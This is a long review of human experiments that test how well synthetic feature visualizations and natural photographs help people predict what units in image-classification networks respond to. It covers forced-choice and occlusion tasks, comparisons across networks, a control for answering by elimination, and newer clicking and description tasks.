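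A choice between two photographs carries at most one bit, however complicated the unit is, so a full score doesn't show that a participant understands everything the unit responds to. A participant could score the full bit on every question about the unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars without noticing that it responds to cars, if the correct photographs always showed cats.

### Experts, newcomers and tidy units

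Borowski and colleagues expected experts, meaning people who knew about neural networks, to do better than newcomers. Their second experiment had 10 experts and 13 newcomers. The researchers told the newcomers that a computer program had "favorite images" and asked which query photograph would be another favorite. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.44). The effect of reference type did not differ significantly between the groups either (p = 0.53), and both did clearly better with photographs as references.

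With groups this small, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also divided the experts by familiarity with feature visualization, but found no consistent pattern. As familiarity increased, accuracy with synthetic references fell in the first experiment and rose in the second. Some of these subgroups contained only one person. Computational neuroscientists, many of whom knew similar images made for monkey and rodent brain cells, did about as well as the other experts.

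It's less surprising that expertise made so little difference if the task is mainly to judge which images look alike, since knowing how a convolutional layer works doesn't help much with that. But the study didn't test people who had spent months studying the units of this particular network, as some of the researchers who work with Olah have. Such people might recognize a high-low frequency detector at once, and their kind of expertise probably matters most for interpreting unusual features.

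The result suggested that researchers could test explanations on many ordinary people instead of a few specialists. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on a crowdsourcing site with some of the same units, and photographs again did better than synthetic images. The photographs' advantage therefore doesn't depend on a quiet room and a researcher nearby to explain the task.

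Borowski and colleagues used the nine interpretable-looking units in the first experiment to check whether published pictures are unrepresentative. Seven of the units came from an overview in *Feature Visualization*, and the researchers chose the other two. Participants did slightly better on these nine than on the random units. The difference was not significant for synthetic references (p = 0.18) or natural ones (p = 0.59) alone, but it was significant when the researchers pooled them (p = 0.035). They concluded that any effect of hand-picking is small.

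This evidence is limited because each participant answered only nine questions about hand-picked units per kind of reference, so a single mistake changed that person's score by 11 percentage points. Participants also scored 92% with natural references, which left little room for improvement. Still, the test should have shown a large gap if the published pictures were far easier to use than typical ones. The result also implies that a researcher's impression that a picture is clear isn't a very good guide to how much it will help somebody else.

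### Do photographs have an unfair advantage?

The query images in these experiments were always photographs, which may have given natural references an advantage over synthetic ones, because photographs resemble each other in lighting, composition and background. For example, if a unit responds to dog fur and many of the photographs that activate it most show dogs in snow, a participant could choose the correct query by looking for snow, without thinking about fur. A synthetic image wouldn't provide that clue, even if it showed fur very accurately.

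Borowski and colleagues accept that natural reference images may simply look more like the query images. But they argue that feature visualizations are supposed to explain how units respond to natural images, and that practical uses of these explanations involve natural images too.

This is a good reply for someone choosing between the two methods. If the goal is to predict how a unit will respond to photographs, the references that lead to more correct predictions are better, and their initial advantage doesn't matter much. The comparison would be unfair only if people needed to predict responses to synthetic images, which they rarely do outside research on the method itself.

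The reply is weaker as an argument about understanding. One reason to make synthetic images is to separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it, as snow might appear alongside dogs. Someone who thinks the unit responds to snow and someone who thinks it responds to fur will give the same answer whenever the correct query has both and the wrong query has neither. Their answers differ only when one appears without the other, as in a picture of a dog indoors or an empty snowy field. Such cases were probably uncommon, since the queries came from the two extremes of activation. The experiment can therefore show that photographs help people make more correct predictions, but not that they give people a more correct idea of what activates the unit.

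There is some evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that participants just match a photograph of a spaniel to other photographs of spaniels. Zimmermann and colleagues examined 18 of the units from the first experiment and found that the natural reference images seldom had the same ImageNet label as the query image. They used photographs from a different part of ImageNet, so the overlap in the original experiment may have been somewhat different. Labels also don't describe backgrounds, so the check can't rule out that participants matched images by a shared background such as snow.

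Geirhos and colleagues found that a network processes feature visualizations along very different paths from photographs, and they suggest this as another possible explanation for the photographs' advantage. If so, the synthetic references would do worse because they contain the wrong cues, and not only because their style differs from that of the queries. But Geirhos and colleagues studied units in the last layer, while Borowski and colleagues asked about units in earlier layers. Both explanations also predict the same scores in the original task, so we can't use those scores to tell which is right.

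Questions from readers of the first study, including Olah, led Zimmermann and colleagues to design a better test, in which overall resemblance is useless as a clue. Participants see two copies of the same photograph, each with a different part covered, and choose the copy that activates the unit more. If one copy covers the dog and the other covers the snow, the scene, lighting and camera angle are the same in both, so a participant has to decide whether the dog or the snow matters.

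### What a best case can't show

Nearly every choice in the design made the task easier. Participants had unlimited time, practice questions, feedback after every answer and a personal explanation from a researcher. In the first experiment, they saw both strongly and weakly activating images. Most importantly, they never had to compare two photographs with similar activations.

Borowski and colleagues did this deliberately, to estimate the most that people could get from the images. Such an estimate is especially informative when it is low. If participants had scored 55% with every advantage, there would have been little reason to expect better results from the images in ordinary use. In *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, Klein and Brendel also looked for an upper bound, by having people match sets of photographs to feature visualizations.

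A score of 82% shows that synthetic images can help people tell the photographs that activate a unit most from those that activate it least. It doesn't show how often they would be right about ordinary photographs, most of which fall in between. A participant in this task would answer every question about the two striped units described earlier, A and B, correctly and still not know that the units respond differently to faint stripes.

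The ranking of the two methods could also change in harder cases. The experiment tested only the best case, in which photographs were more useful than synthetic images for telling extreme activations apart. Photographs may well be more useful for moderate activations too, and synthetic images might not help at all there. But photographs might lose their advantage if it depended on backgrounds that are common only among the strongest examples.

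Accuracy could also be higher than 82% under other conditions. The synthetic images were made with the 2017 method at its standard settings, and Borowski and colleagues note that adjusting the settings for each layer might have improved the images. Participants didn't know which layer a unit was in, and they never saw synthetic images and photographs together, although Olah and colleagues recommend using both. The experiments also covered only one network and one way of making synthetic images.

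Borowski's doctoral thesis, *Toward Understanding Visual Perception in Machines with Human Psychophysics* (2022), concludes that claims about an explanation method have to match the experiment. For example, a claim that people can use feature visualizations to find the exact region that drives a unit needs a test in which they have to find it. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) uses such a test, asking people to predict where in a new image a feature will activate. For claims about ordinary photographs, the obvious next step was to use query images whose activations were more alike, as Borowski and colleagues planned at the end of their paper.

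## Larger crowd tests on harder questions and newer networks

The test with two covered copies of one photograph should suit synthetic images well. If optimization can separate what excites a unit from what merely appears beside it, such as a dog's eyes from the face around them, someone who has studied the synthetic images should know what causes the unit to respond and be able to predict how covering part of a photograph will change its activation. Zimmermann and colleagues based their 2021 experiment on this reasoning.

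### Covering part of a photograph

To make each question, a program took one of the 20 photographs, out of about 600,000, that activated a unit most strongly and tried a plain square in every position on it. The square's sides were 40% as long as the picture's, so it hid about a sixth of the area. The program kept two copies, the one in which the square reduced the activation most and the one in which it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit strongly.

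Five groups of 50 crowd workers took part, and each group saw different references:

- nine synthetic images made with the 2017 method
- nine natural exemplars
- five natural exemplars and four synthetic images
- nine natural exemplars, blurred everywhere except in the square region that best preserved the activation
- no references at all

Each participant answered 18 main questions without feedback, one for each of 18 Inception-V1 units from Borowski and colleagues' first experiment. The researchers also calculated how well simple rules would have done on the same questions without references. The table includes the best two rules.

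| References or rule | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Synthetic images | 67% (±4) |
| Natural exemplars, mixture or blurred exemplars | 66% to 67% |
| No references | 60% (±3) |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: hide the plainer area | 63% |

Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthetic images. The group without references did significantly worse than the other four, which didn't differ significantly from one another. Two of the researchers answered all the questions and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so careless answers don't explain the low scores.

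The photographs' earlier advantage of 10 points or more had also disappeared. Photographs had still done better when crowd workers answered the original question, so the new question probably removed the advantage, not the new participants. We'd expect this if people in the original task had partly been matching whole scenes. But there was also less room for a difference to show. Only seven points separate synthetic images from no references at all, and with margins of three to five points, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of three or four.

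Seven points is also a small gain for the effort, amounting to between one and two extra correct answers over 18 questions. Participants took roughly 4 to 9 seconds per question, and longer when they had references. Sessions lasted 397 seconds on average with references and 210 seconds without. Some of the extra three minutes probably went to practice questions, which people with references had to repeat until they got a whole block right. Even so, people with either kind of reference spent noticeably more time for about one more correct answer.

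### Clues in the photographs themselves

People without references still scored 60%, so they must sometimes have been able to answer from the query photographs alone. One simple rule is to choose the copy that leaves the main object visible, and another is to choose the copy whose square hides a low-contrast area, such as blue sky. Both rules score within about four percentage points of people who had nine synthetic images to study.

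The 63% for the main-object rule also depends on how the researchers counted. Three of them marked the main object in every photograph, but about a third of the questions had no clear one, so they replaced those answers with a coin toss. Averaging the three people's scores gives 63%. Taking a majority vote among them gives 70%, higher than any group of crowd workers managed with references. Comparing the vote with a single participant isn't fair, because it pools three people's judgement, but the result still makes it harder to argue that the references told people much they couldn't have guessed from the query.

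Average scores also don't show whether people read the references in the same way. For that, Zimmermann and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two people agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The values in this experiment were at most 0.40. At 0.40, two people who each pick the left copy half the time would give the same answer to 70% of the questions.

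People who saw only synthetic images agreed with one another less than people who saw ordinary photographs, alone or mixed with synthetic images. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people are more used to photographs and so pick up the same information from them. Both kinds of reference led to the same average accuracy, but conclusions drawn from synthetic images depended more on the viewer, which matters when one person on a team reads the image and the rest rely on that reading.

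The simple rule that best matched people's choices was to hide whatever a model of where people look predicted to be less eye-catching. What stood out in the query probably influenced many participants, whether or not they had references.

### What a square can and can't test

Synthetic images should have helped participants more than photographs on this task if they isolate causes, but they did no better. However, the fixed-size square is large enough to hide an eye and much of the face around it, so a participant who thinks the unit needs an eye and one who thinks it needs a face will often choose the same copy. The task is therefore a crude test of the claim that synthetic images help people make this kind of distinction.

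Textures are also a problem, because if fur fills the photograph, two copies with different sixths hidden activate the unit almost equally. The difference in activation between copies varied widely, and people tended to do better when it was larger. Covering part of a photograph with a square also can't change a colour while leaving the shape alone, or show whether an eye on an empty background would be enough to excite the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limit how precisely the test can target a feature, and suggest trying other interventions.

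They checked whether the squares confused the network. For 97.8% of the photographs, the network's five most likely labels for the covered and uncovered versions had at least one label in common. This is a lenient check, but it makes it unlikely that the covered photographs were meaningless to the network.

Scores varied much more between units than between kinds of reference. One unit in the eighth layer, which seems to respond to yellow and black together, was fairly easy with any kind of reference. People did worse than chance on one unit in the second layer, and neither the references nor the query made clear what that unit responded to.

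### Nine networks

These results all concerned Inception-V1, the network on which researchers had largely developed the 2017 recipe. Newer networks might have been easier to understand. A larger network has more units, so each unit might not need to represent several things, and a network trained on more images might rely on features closer to the ones people use. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested both ideas.

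Their oldest network was GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1), which has 6.8 million parameters. The largest was ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network with 89 million. DenseNet-201, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 differed in depth and width. Of two further versions of ResNet-50, one was trained to resist adversarial examples, and the other, Clip ResNet-50, was trained on 400 million samples from the LAION collection instead of about a million from ImageNet. ViT-B and Clip ViT-B were vision transformers, the first trained on ImageNet and the second on LAION.

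The researchers went back to the original question in its eighteen-image layout, so participants could again benefit from overall resemblance. They chose 84 units per network at random, and 30 people judged each unit. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks.

With natural exemplars, people were right about 80% of the time on every network. The paper shows each network's score only as a bar in a chart. Most of the differences between networks were not significant, though ConvNeXt-B and the transformers scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet. The researchers had decided beforehand that a gap of ten points would matter in practice, and they found no practically relevant difference between networks.

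Synthetic images did worse than photographs on all seven networks where they were tested, all of which were convolutional. The researchers left out the two transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to make synthetic images for that kind of network, and the one published method had a step they found hard to justify.

Fixed settings would have favored some networks over others, so a program searched, for each unit, for the strongest diversity term that still produced images that activated the unit at least as strongly as the best photographs. This partly answers the objection that standard settings had made synthetic images less useful in the earlier experiments. But a strong diversity term may have made the references harder to read, and the experiment didn't include a weaker setting for comparison.

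People did substantially better with synthetic images from the adversarially robust ResNet-50 than with those from the ordinary ResNet-50, and significantly better than with those from every other network except GoogLeNet. Photographs were still far more useful for this network. Robust training stops a network from responding to many of the tiny patterns that mean nothing to people, so activation maximization has fewer of them to exploit. The improvement suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the network's sensitivity to such patterns, and that training can reduce that difficulty.

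Scores with synthetic images also tended to fall as the networks got better at classifying photographs. That trend comes from seven networks that differ in many other ways, and GoogLeNet may have done well because researchers had spent years tuning the method on it.

For people who use these images at work, the confidence ratings matter at least as much as the scores. Confident answers were right more often than unsure ones on almost all the networks when people saw photographs, but on two networks at most when they saw synthetic images. So someone who feels sure of their reading of a synthetic image can't take that as a sign that it's correct, and can't save effort by checking only the units that seemed doubtful.

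Difficult units were also hard to identify in advance. A unit's depth in the network clearly predicted its score only for the two networks trained on LAION, where units in later layers were easier (rank correlations of 0.39 and 0.64). How rarely a unit was active and how sharply its activity stood out within the image made little difference.

The researchers estimate that testing every unit in GoogLeNet this way would cost around $25,000, which is a reason to want an automatic substitute. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed a score that correlates well with the human results. According to the paper's companion page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the score also ranks the nine networks in much the same order as the human results do. The score can help extend the results to more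 units, but this agreement isn't a replication, because the comparison uses the same human answers.

### Slightly less extreme photographs

The 80% comes from the easiest possible version of the question. With the references taken from the top 180 photographs, the correct query was one of the next 20, out of more than a million. For ResNet-50 and Clip ResNet-50, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with queries closer to the middle:

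| Difficulty | Source of the strongly activating query | Share of photographs that activate the unit more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | just below the references | about 0.02% |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 1% |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 5% |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 15% |

They moved the weakly activating queries away from the bottom in the same way and kept the references as they were.

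Accuracy with photographs dropped sharply at medium difficulty and kept falling as the questions got harder. With synthetic images, it was close to chance at medium difficulty, and the researchers didn't test them further.

The medium questions aren't very hard in absolute terms. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of others do, and the participant only had to tell it apart from one near the opposite end. Borowski and colleagues' correct queries had come from roughly the top 0.2%, and someone who understood the unit would find the move from there to the top 1% a small change. The earlier worry that an image of the maximum might not help with ordinary photographs therefore seems justified for these networks, and the difficulty starts with photographs that still activate the unit strongly.

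Zimmermann and colleagues also examined whether the harder questions were fair. The references would show the wrong thing if a unit responded to one thing at the very top of its range and to something else a little lower down. For 15 GoogLeNet units, the distribution of activations had a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate bump at the top. The researchers concluded that the harder queries probably reflected the same kind of behaviour as the references.

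I don't think a smooth curve can settle this, because a unit's responses to cats and to cars could easily overlap and add up to a smooth curve.

If the strongest photographs all showed cats and the slightly weaker ones included cars, the curve would still have one peak, but the references would mislead people about the cars and so would fail as explanations.

Units that were easy in the easy version of the task weren't reliably easy in the harder ones. So a clear set of reference images doesn't reliably indicate how well someone will predict the unit's response to less extreme photographs.

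### The picture or the unit

These experiments change the picture and keep the unit the same, so they show that the picture affects difficulty. They are less informative about how much of the difficulty comes from the unit. If it all came from the unit, the units that people found hard with photographs should also be hard with synthetic images. In the 2023 data, the two sets of scores were moderately correlated for a few networks, with no general trend. Some of the mismatch is noise, because with 30 answers per unit, each score is uncertain by several points.

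*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared single neurons with learned combinations of neurons. Its first version, *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), describes three experiments on ResNet-50, the first two of which used only photographs as references.

The idea is that a neuron may be polysemantic because the network stores each pattern across many neurons. For each of 80 neurons, mostly the ones from the 2023 study, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated it most. They put the activations of the neuron's whole layer into a table A, with a row for each photograph, and looked for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

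A ≈ UW, with no negative numbers in U or W

Each of the ten rows of W is a combination of neurons, and U records how strongly each combination is present in each photograph. Because W and U have no negative entries, the combinations cannot cancel each other out. The researchers kept the combination that was most often the strongest and chose new reference photographs that activated it.

| References | Single neurons | Learned combinations |
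| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Photographs, with the two sides matched by subject | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| As above, but with four of the nine images on each side synthetic | 74.1% | 80.0% |

The 78.8% also serves as a replication of the 2023 result. Colin and colleagues read a score of 83.0% for ResNet-50 off the 2023 chart and judged the two results similar enough, since the units weren't quite the same. The new score supports the earlier one for photographs, but not the one for synthetic images, which they didn't test separately.

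The researchers ran the second experiment because they had noticed a shortcut in the first. In one question, the weakly activating photographs showed monkeys, so a participant could reject the query with a monkey in it without knowing what the neuron responded to. The second experiment made this harder by matching the subjects of the strongly and weakly activating images. The gap between neurons and combinations grew from about 5 points to about 9, but the change was not statistically significant, and the researchers thought the matching had only partly worked.

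Both sides of the comparison used photographs, so the gain of 5 to 9 points must come from the choice of unit. The gain was largest in the deepest part of the network, where it reached 17 points in the second experiment. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also found that combinations called principal components were easier to interpret than neurons in AlexNet, an older image network. So some of the difficulty would remain however good the pictures became, at least while people keep explaining single neurons in these networks.

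There are two reasons to be cautious about this gain. First, it depends partly on how a researcher picks the combination. When Colin and colleagues chose it by its strength across 2,900 photographs instead of 300, accuracy was 81%, not significantly better than for single neurons (p = 0.16). Second, each combination covers only part of what the original neuron responds to. To understand the whole neuron, a person might have to study several easy displays instead of one hard one, and the experiments didn't measure whether that takes less effort overall.

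Only the third experiment used synthetic images, which were made with MACO. People did significantly worse than in the second experiment. For single neurons in the deepest part of the network, accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 80.2% in the first experiment. Colin and colleagues suggest that mixed displays may increase cognitive load, but they didn't measure it. A simpler possible explanation is that participants had fewer useful references, because synthetic images replaced four of the nine photographs on each side. Comparing five photographs with the same five plus four synthetic images would show whether the synthetic ones do any harm.

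## Whether forced-choice scores measure understanding

Nearly all of these results come from people choosing between two pictures. A person can sometimes choose correctly without knowing what the unit responds to, and a control experiment that Colin and colleagues published in May 2026 gives an idea of how often. How much this matters depends on what the scores are meant to measure.

### Predicting, rating, naming and pointing

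*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides evaluations of explanations into three levels. In application-grounded evaluation, people use the explanation in real work, such as making a diagnosis. In human-grounded evaluation, they do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Functionally grounded evaluation replaces people with a measurable stand-in, such as how few parts a model has. The forced-choice experiments are all human-grounded, so they don't directly test whether feature visualizations help anyone find a fault in a network.

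Doshi-Velez and Kim list three examples of human-grounded tasks. In "binary forced choice", people see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they work out how the input would have to change to produce a different output. Despite its name, the forced-choice task that Borowski and colleagues used is a kind of forward simulation, because participants predict the network's response rather than judge the explanation.

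The experiment with two covered copies of a photograph comes closer to counterfactual simulation, and Zimmermann and colleagues call it "counterfactual-inspired". But the researchers made the change themselves, and participants only predicted its effect. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes a similar test, in which people see an altered input and predict the model's output.

Prediction tasks measure the accuracy part of effectiveness better than the completeness part, since someone who has noticed only one of a unit's meanings can still score well. A low score is also hard to interpret. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) points out that simulation tests cover both faithfulness (whether the explanation matches the model) and intelligibility (whether a person can understand it). A participant may therefore get the same low score because the picture is misleading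 or because it is unreadable.

Ratings of confidence or intuitiveness measure satisfaction. They are most like choosing the better of two explanations, since both record an opinion without testing whether it is right.

Naming doesn't clearly match anything on Doshi-Velez and Kim's list, but it resembles what researchers do when they label a unit for colleagues. It measures whether people can pass on what they have learned. It misses knowledge that they can't easily put into words, and someone or something has to judge the description.

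Pointing is a form of forward simulation that requires a more detailed answer. A participant clicks on one of thousands of positions in a photograph instead of choosing between two options, so a correct answer is less likely to be a lucky guess. But if the feature is always somewhere in the photograph, the task doesn't test whether the participant can recognize when it is absent.

Researchers can learn something about efficiency by timing any of these tasks, but none of the tasks measures effort directly, as a workload questionnaire is meant to. How much time is acceptable depends on the work. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a decision at a patient's bedside with scientific work, where someone may be willing to spend hours on an explanation.

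### Choosing by elimination

If the weakly activating references all show corn and so does one of the query photographs, a participant can reject that photograph and click the other without any idea of what the unit responds to. Colin and colleagues give a real question like this, where it is easy to see that the unit isn't a corn detector but hard to say what the strongly activating photographs have in common.

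In the original task, Zimmermann and colleagues asked which set of references fitted the query better, so that participants could be "completely agnostic with respect to the true semantics of the task". This wording is sensible when most participants have never heard of a unit, but it also lets them succeed by sorting pictures.

To estimate how often elimination works, Colin and colleagues kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000. If the task measured only whether people understood what activates the unit, they should have scored 50%, because these photographs carry little or no information about that.

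Participants did better on both networks tested. On ResNet-50, 62 participants gave 2,480 answers and were right 60.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). On ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, 46 participants gave 1,840 answers and were right 53.6% of the time (51.3% to 55.9%).

The difference between the two baselines matters when researchers compare networks. With the original references, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 had scored 80%. Subtracting the baselines reverses the order:

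| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original references | 83% | 80% |
| Mid-ranked references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Ratio | 1.38 | 1.49 |
| Share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

(The paper gives the second difference as 27, which matches the first version by Colin and colleagues, where the baseline was 53%.)

The first two corrections have precedents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the usefulness of an explanation as the difference between people's accuracy with and without it. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) uses the ratio of the two accuracies. ViT-B/32 is ahead on both measures here.

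The last row of the table comes from a different assumption. Suppose participants recognize what activates the unit on a share k of the questions, and on the rest do only as well as people in the control, who are right with probability b. Their total score is then

s = k + (1 − k)b, so k = (s − b)/(1 − b)

This gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which are nearly equal. Subtraction counts a 23-point gain the same whether there were 40 or 46 points left to gain. But the formula for k assumes that elimination works equally well on the questions where recognition fails, and nobody has checked this.

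The reversal is also within the margin of error. Uncertainty in the baselines alone gives the 3.4-point difference a margin of about 3 points. The original scores are averages over 84 units per network, and the standard deviation between units was about 15 points in a pilot by Zimmermann and colleagues. Including that variation widens the margin to about 5 points. The control therefore shows that the raw scores don't establish that ResNet-50 is easier to understand, but it doesn't show that ResNet-50 is harder to understand.

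### Whether elimination counts as understanding

One could object that the weakly activating images are part of the explanation. Borowski and colleagues included them on purpose, and learning that corn leaves a unit inactive is learning something true about the unit. On this view, a score of 60% shows that this half of the explanation is informative by itself, and subtracting that score removes some real understanding.

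This is partly right, but knowledge gained by elimination has limited use. For example, if a unit responds to wheels and is least active for corn, a person who knows only about the corn can choose correctly between a car and a field of corn, but has to guess between a car and a dog. The forced-choice task always includes a query from the weakly activating end, so this knowledge helps much more often than it would with ordinary photographs.

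When Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder by moving the queries towards the middle of the activation range, accuracy dropped sharply. The weakly activating query also became less like the weakly activating references, which made it harder to eliminate. Some of the drop may therefore come from this difficulty, and not only from participants' poor understanding of what activates the unit.

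Zimmermann and colleagues argue that their task closely mirrors how researchers study units in practice. The task resembles the early part of that work, when a researcher looks at strongly activating images and guesses what they share. But later the researcher usually has to say what the unit does, and knowing only what it doesn't do isn't enough.

The control is an imperfect test of elimination. No condition had mid-ranked photographs on both sides, so some of the extra accuracy could come from the queries themselves. When Borowski and colleagues showed no references, people scored close to 50%, but that was on a different network. The mid-ranked photographs may also have misled people who looked for a theme in them, in which case elimination works more often than the control suggests.

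The 2021 experiments by Colin and colleagues show that a meaningless explanation can make people worse at predicting a network's labels. Participants learned to predict which of two labels a network would give a photograph, and some saw heatmaps made without using the network. In a test with two kinds of fox, people who saw these heatmaps were right 48.5% of the time at the end, compared with 58.8% for people who saw no heatmaps. In a test with leaves, they did slightly better than people without heatmaps. Each group had only about 30 people, but a meaningless explanation and no explanation clearly aren't interchangeable as baselines.

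The finding that photographs help people more than synthetic images do still stands. The control used only photographs, so nobody knows how often elimination works with synthetic references. It may work less often, since a synthetic image that barely activates the unit is unlikely to look like corn. The shortcut would then help people more when the references are photographs. But Borowski and colleagues also tested layouts with no weakly activating references, and people still did better with photographs. Elimination could therefore explain only part of the advantage of photographs in the eighteen-image layout.

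Language-model research has a similar problem. In one common test, a language model reads a description of a feature and decides whether the marked words in a passage fit it. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that passages where the feature was inactive usually had more marks than passages where it was active. Given the number of marks in the inactive passages, a rule that ignored the description and only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Chen recommends reporting each score alongside the best score possible without the explanation, and running each test with shuffled explanations as well. For feature visualizations, shuffling would mean showing people the reference images for a different unit.

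Chen found that you can tell little about an explanation from the level of its score, but didn't find that published rankings of features were wrong. The forced-choice results seem similar. A score of 80% doesn't mean that people understand 80% of units, or even that they recognized the pattern in most questions, but comparing two kinds of reference for the same units can still be informative.

### Clicking on the feature

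Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with their clicking and description tasks, which have no wrong photograph to eliminate.

Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) introduced the clicking task in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* because they wanted a question that people couldn't solve just because the two queries showed very different things. To score a click, a program makes a heatmap of the new photograph with RISE, a method that repeatedly hides random parts of an image and measures how the response changes. The program then blurs the heatmap slightly so that a click one pixel off doesn't count as a miss.

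The program then finds p, the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the value at the click. It does the same for the heatmap's average value and calls the result p_μ. The score is

s = 0.5 · p/p_μ, if p is below p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ), otherwise

In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, a feature that responds to ears might produce a mostly dark heatmap with a bright patch on the head. If 70% of the pixels are at or below the average brightness, p_μ is 0.70. A participant who clicks just beside an ear, on a pixel at least as bright as 94% of the image (p = 0.94), would score 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.94 − 0.70)/0.30 = 0.90. Clicking on a patch of grass with p = 0.35 would score 0.5 × 0.35/0.70 = 0.25.

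The click beside the ear would have scored 0.94 on percentile alone. Colin and colleagues added the adjustment because features differ in how widely their responses spread, and they wanted 0.5 to mean a click on a spot of average brightness for every feature.

A random click, however, differs from a click on an average spot. If someone clicks anywhere with equal probability, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the expected score is 0.75 − 0.5p_μ, which is 0.40 for the dog. The expected score is 0.50 only when exactly half the pixels are at or below the average. The first version of the paper stated that random clicks score 0.5 in expectation, but the revised version no longer does.

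A participant who ignored the explanation would probably click on the main object rather than at random, and in the experiment with covered photographs a rule based on the main object did about as well as people who had references. Clicking on the main object may therefore be a shortcut, and it may work better for some networks than for others, which is the same problem Colin and colleagues criticized in the forced-choice task. They argue that participants in the clicking task must rely on "genuine understanding" because there is no distractor to exploit, but they didn't test how well people click without an explanation.

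The new task has the advantage of using photographs that are closer to ordinary ones than queries chosen because they activate a feature most or least. The researchers drew one image at random from each of 559 broad classes in ImageNet and picked the three features that mattered most to the network's prediction for that image. But each photograph still contains something the feature responds to, so the task doesn't penalize a participant who would see ears in any photograph.

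### Describing it in words

The program calculates two scores for the descriptions, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility measures how well a participant's words match the nine photographs that activate the feature most. The program crops each photograph around the spot where the response peaks, then compares the words with the crops using CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions. Plausibility scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, while descriptions paired with a different feature's images average about 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

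The agreement and plausibility scores detect different failures. If people see nothing clear, they will probably write different things, so agreement will be low. But agreement will be high if they all make the same mistake, which only the plausibility score can reveal.

Plausibility, though, measures how well the words fit what is visible in the crops, not what the network uses. If a feature responds to the texture of a turtle's shell, "turtle" may fit all nine crops well even though the feature wouldn't respond to a turtle whose shell is hidden. Colin and colleagues accept that an outside network can't directly measure whether a description is correct, but they use one because there is no reliable way to match words to features with the networks under study. Six other scoring networks also ranked the larger supervised network above the four others of similar size, so the main comparison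 doesn't depend on one scorer.

### Six networks compared

About 440 people took part, and 377 passed the quality checks. According to the shorter account by Colin and colleagues, 228 participants did the clicking task, which leaves 149 for the descriptions. ViT-S and ViT-B are a smaller and a larger transformer trained on labelled photographs. The others are foundation models, which companies train on very large collections of images for many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learn from images with text.

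| Network | Clicking (0 to 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models on clicking, plausibility and agreement. Networks that did well on clicking also tended to do well on the descriptions (correlations of 0.84 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement). This suggests that the scores reflect more than the quirks of one task, although six networks are very few for a correlation.

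The size of ViT-B's lead depends on which heatmap method defines the right answers. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with another method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP.

These results also don't show what Zimmermann and colleagues would have found in their comparison of nine networks if participants couldn't have answered by elimination. Colin and colleagues changed the task, but they also studied sparse autoencoder features instead of single units, looked only at each network's final representation and added heatmaps to the display. Any of these changes could have revealed differences that the earlier study missed. The choice of unit is a plausible explanation, since Colin and colleagues had already found that ResNet-50 was easier to interpret than an older network, VGG16, only when people studied learned combinations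 of neurons.

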